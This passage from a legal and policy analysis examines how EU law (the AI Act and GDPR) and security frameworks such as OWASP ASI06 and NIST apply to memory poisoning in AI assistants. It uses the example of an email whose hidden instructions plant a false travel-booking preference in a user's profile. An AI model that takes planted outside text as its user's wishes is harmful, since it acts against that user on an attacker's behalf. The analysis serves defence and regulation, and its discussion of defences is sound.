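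An ordinary travel assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not protect the traveller's bookings. It would apply if her employer used an assistant with memory to help decide whom to promote, and a rival had planted a false note about her performance. The protection is not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For most high-risk uses, providers will assess their own compliance, though authorities can investigate and impose fines.

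Article 55 covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers have to test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

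The traveller's assistant may run on such a model, but her memory is part of the product around the model. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers likewise concentrates its security measures on theft of the model's parameters. Pulipaka and colleagues found large differences in how readily models saved false memories under the same attack, so one could argue that providers should test for this. Since a slightly overpriced flight is not a systemic risk, the argument would be stronger for an attack that planted the same false medical or political claim in millions of profiles.

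### Whether a planted preference is inaccurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, does not mention AI memory, so applying it to planted entries requires legal interpretation. Its duties fall on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the company that offers it.

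Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, whether true or false. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments can also be personal data. The sentence "She prefers to book through Corvane Travel" is about the traveller and is stored in her profile, so it is almost certainly personal data.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose for which the controller uses it, and requires the controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. An assistant might choose a booking firm for a user based on a memory entry that records a preference she has never had. On the most natural reading of the article, that entry is inaccurate, whether an attacker planted it or the assistant recorded it by mistake.

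The wording of the entry could change this conclusion. "An email from Corvane Travel says that she prefers the firm" is an accurate record of the email, though it becomes misleading if the assistant uses it as evidence of her wishes. Storing the source may therefore help a company comply with the law as well as resist attacks, but only if the assistant does not treat the firm's claim as her preference when it makes a booking.

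The traveller has several rights that could help her:

- Under Article 15, she can ask for a copy of her data. This could reveal entries that the product's settings page omits. If the data did not come from her, she can also ask for any available information about its source.
- Under Article 16, she can have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. The company normally has one month to respond to such a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex.
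- Under Article 19, the company has to tell those to whom it disclosed the data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

The right to know the source resembles a right to provenance, but it covers only available information. A company that lost the link to the email when it summarised the conversation may have no source to give her. The right to correction should also cover a summary that repeats the false preference, since that summary is also inaccurate. The GDPR leaves the company to find these copies. It also doesn't make clear what should happen to the record of her flight with Corvane Travel, which is accurate even though the assistant chose the firm for a bad reason.

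### Whether it is a personal data breach

A company can hold inaccurate data without having suffered a breach. Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, treats unauthorised alteration as a breach of integrity in its guidance. It is difficult to say whether an assistant that accepted a false sentence has suffered a breach of security.

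The answer probably depends on how the entry got there. If an intruder edits her profile in the company's database, the case is clear. An email whose hidden instructions get past the assistant's safeguards is also a strong candidate, because an outsider has changed her record without authority. Attackers often make authorised software do something unauthorised, so the objection a company might raise, that nobody broke in and its software saved the entry in the normal way, seems weak.

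The objection is stronger if the assistant learned the preference from a plain but false booking confirmation. The software then worked as the developer intended, and the result looks more like an accuracy problem. A "Summarize with AI" button falls between these cases, because the traveller clicked it herself but did not agree to the change in the assistant's memory. These are interpretations, and a regulator or court could classify the cases differently.

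The company has to report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it also has to inform the people affected. A false preference that costs one traveller a few euros would probably not have to be reported, but the company would still have to document it internally. The theft of the entry about the clinic would be much more serious, because the entry reveals information about her health. The company may never find out about planted memories, in which case the 72 hours would never begin.

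A company must guard against attacks whether or not it has to report them. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, including ways to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability, and regular tests of those measures. It doesn't specify memory labels or confirmation prompts. In a 2023 case about an attack on Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the measures were inadequate, but that the controller must show they were appropriate. Attacks on assistants' memory have been public since 2024, so a provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them.

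The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. If the traveller runs OpenClaw on her own laptop for private trips, she has no duties as a controller for the files on it, and there may be no company responsible for their accuracy. A company whose model processes her requests would still have duties for the data it handles.

### The traveller's false entry under each text

The table assumes that the traveller uses a commercial assistant and that the false sentence arrived in an email from Corvane Travel.

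| Text | Does it name user memory? | Does it cover the false entry? | What does it specify? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASI06 | Yes | Yes | Nine guidelines, including scanning, separation and source records | No |
| MITRE AML.T0080.000 | Yes, as a user-specific database | Yes, most clearly if the email contains an instruction | A shared description and one mitigation | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Not as a separate category | Yes, if the email contains an instruction | Terms, and mitigations with their limits | No |
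| NIST control overlays | Not among the example components | Possibly, through general controls | Adapted controls from SP 800-53 | The underlying catalogue binds federal agencies |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Not among the threats it highlights | Probably, as indirect prompt injection | Baseline requirements, including an inventory of assets | No, unless a contract or law requires it |
| Developers' frontier frameworks | No | No | Protection of weights and limits on dangerous capabilities | Mainly company commitments |
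| AI Act, Article 15 | No | No, because the assistant is not high-risk | Resilience against manipulation | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | Probably not, because the duties concern the model | Tests, risk reduction and security for the model | Yes, since August 2025 |
| GDPR | No, but it covers all personal data | Yes, as inaccurate data; possibly also as a breach | Accuracy, correction and appropriate security | Yes, with fines and supervision by authorities |

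The traveller can already use her GDPR rights to ask for the entry to be corrected, but she has to discover it first. The developer could prevent the assistant from saving the entry by following ASI06, which is voluntary.

### Whether user models need their own asset class

One view is that existing security categories are enough for AI memory. Stored memory is data, and security engineers have long known how to control access to data, validate inputs and keep backups. The ETSI standard treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, and NIST builds its overlays from controls that organisations already use. New categories can also add confusion. OWASP, for example, now covers persistent attacks in two lists.

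Supporters of this view can also point to how quickly the products change. ChatGPT moved from short saved entries to summaries generated by a background process in about two years. A rule written in 2024 to protect "saved memories" might not have covered the new summaries, whereas the GDPR covers both because it applies to personal data in any form.

Others argue that memory needs specific attention. The co-lead for ASI06 writes in OWASP's article that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as credentials. *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the paper that proposed AM-Sentry, attributes memory poisoning to a "lack of security-focused memory governance". *Agent Memory and Context Poisoning*, part of a framework from the security vendor Pillar Security, already lists agent memory as an asset. It recommends separating memory by agent and customer and checking the integrity of what is stored.

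The strength of this position depends on whether general controls, properly applied, would have stopped the sentence about Corvane Travel. Many would not have. The assistant had permission to write to the traveller's memory, the database stored the sentence correctly, and encryption protected it. But the assistant treated a statement from an email as if the traveller had made it. Input validation could in principle test for this, but the detectors in MPBench often missed plausible statements. In tests by Li and colleagues, labels that limited each source's authority stopped most such attacks.

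The evidence supports controls designed for memory more clearly than a new legal category. The GDPR's accuracy rules already apply reasonably well to a false preference. Security standards could name stored memory as an asset and require developers to record who made the claim in each entry, prevent outside text from gaining the user's authority, show users everything stored about them, and fix anything that resulted from a false entry. They could also ask for test results at each stage of an attack, since a weak filter can satisfy a general instruction to scan new entries.

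Such a standard could avoid becoming outdated by defining memory by its function, as information about a user that the system keeps and later uses, whether that is a note, a summary or a database entry. The part of the user model that exists only in a model's activations would be much harder to include, because nobody can list those inferences as entries or ask the user to approve each one, and correcting one can change others.

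Naming memory as an asset would not guarantee better protection. The experiments compared technical defences, not companies that followed different standards, so they do not show whether a new category would lead developers to adopt the defences that work. A new category would also burden small developers such as Velida, who reasonably accepts some gaps in a project that only he uses. OWASP says its new *crosswalk* links its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. The crosswalk could connect ASI06 to existing controls such as SI-18 and AC-16, which would be a less burdensome way to start. Standards bodies could then write new requirements only where no existing control fits.
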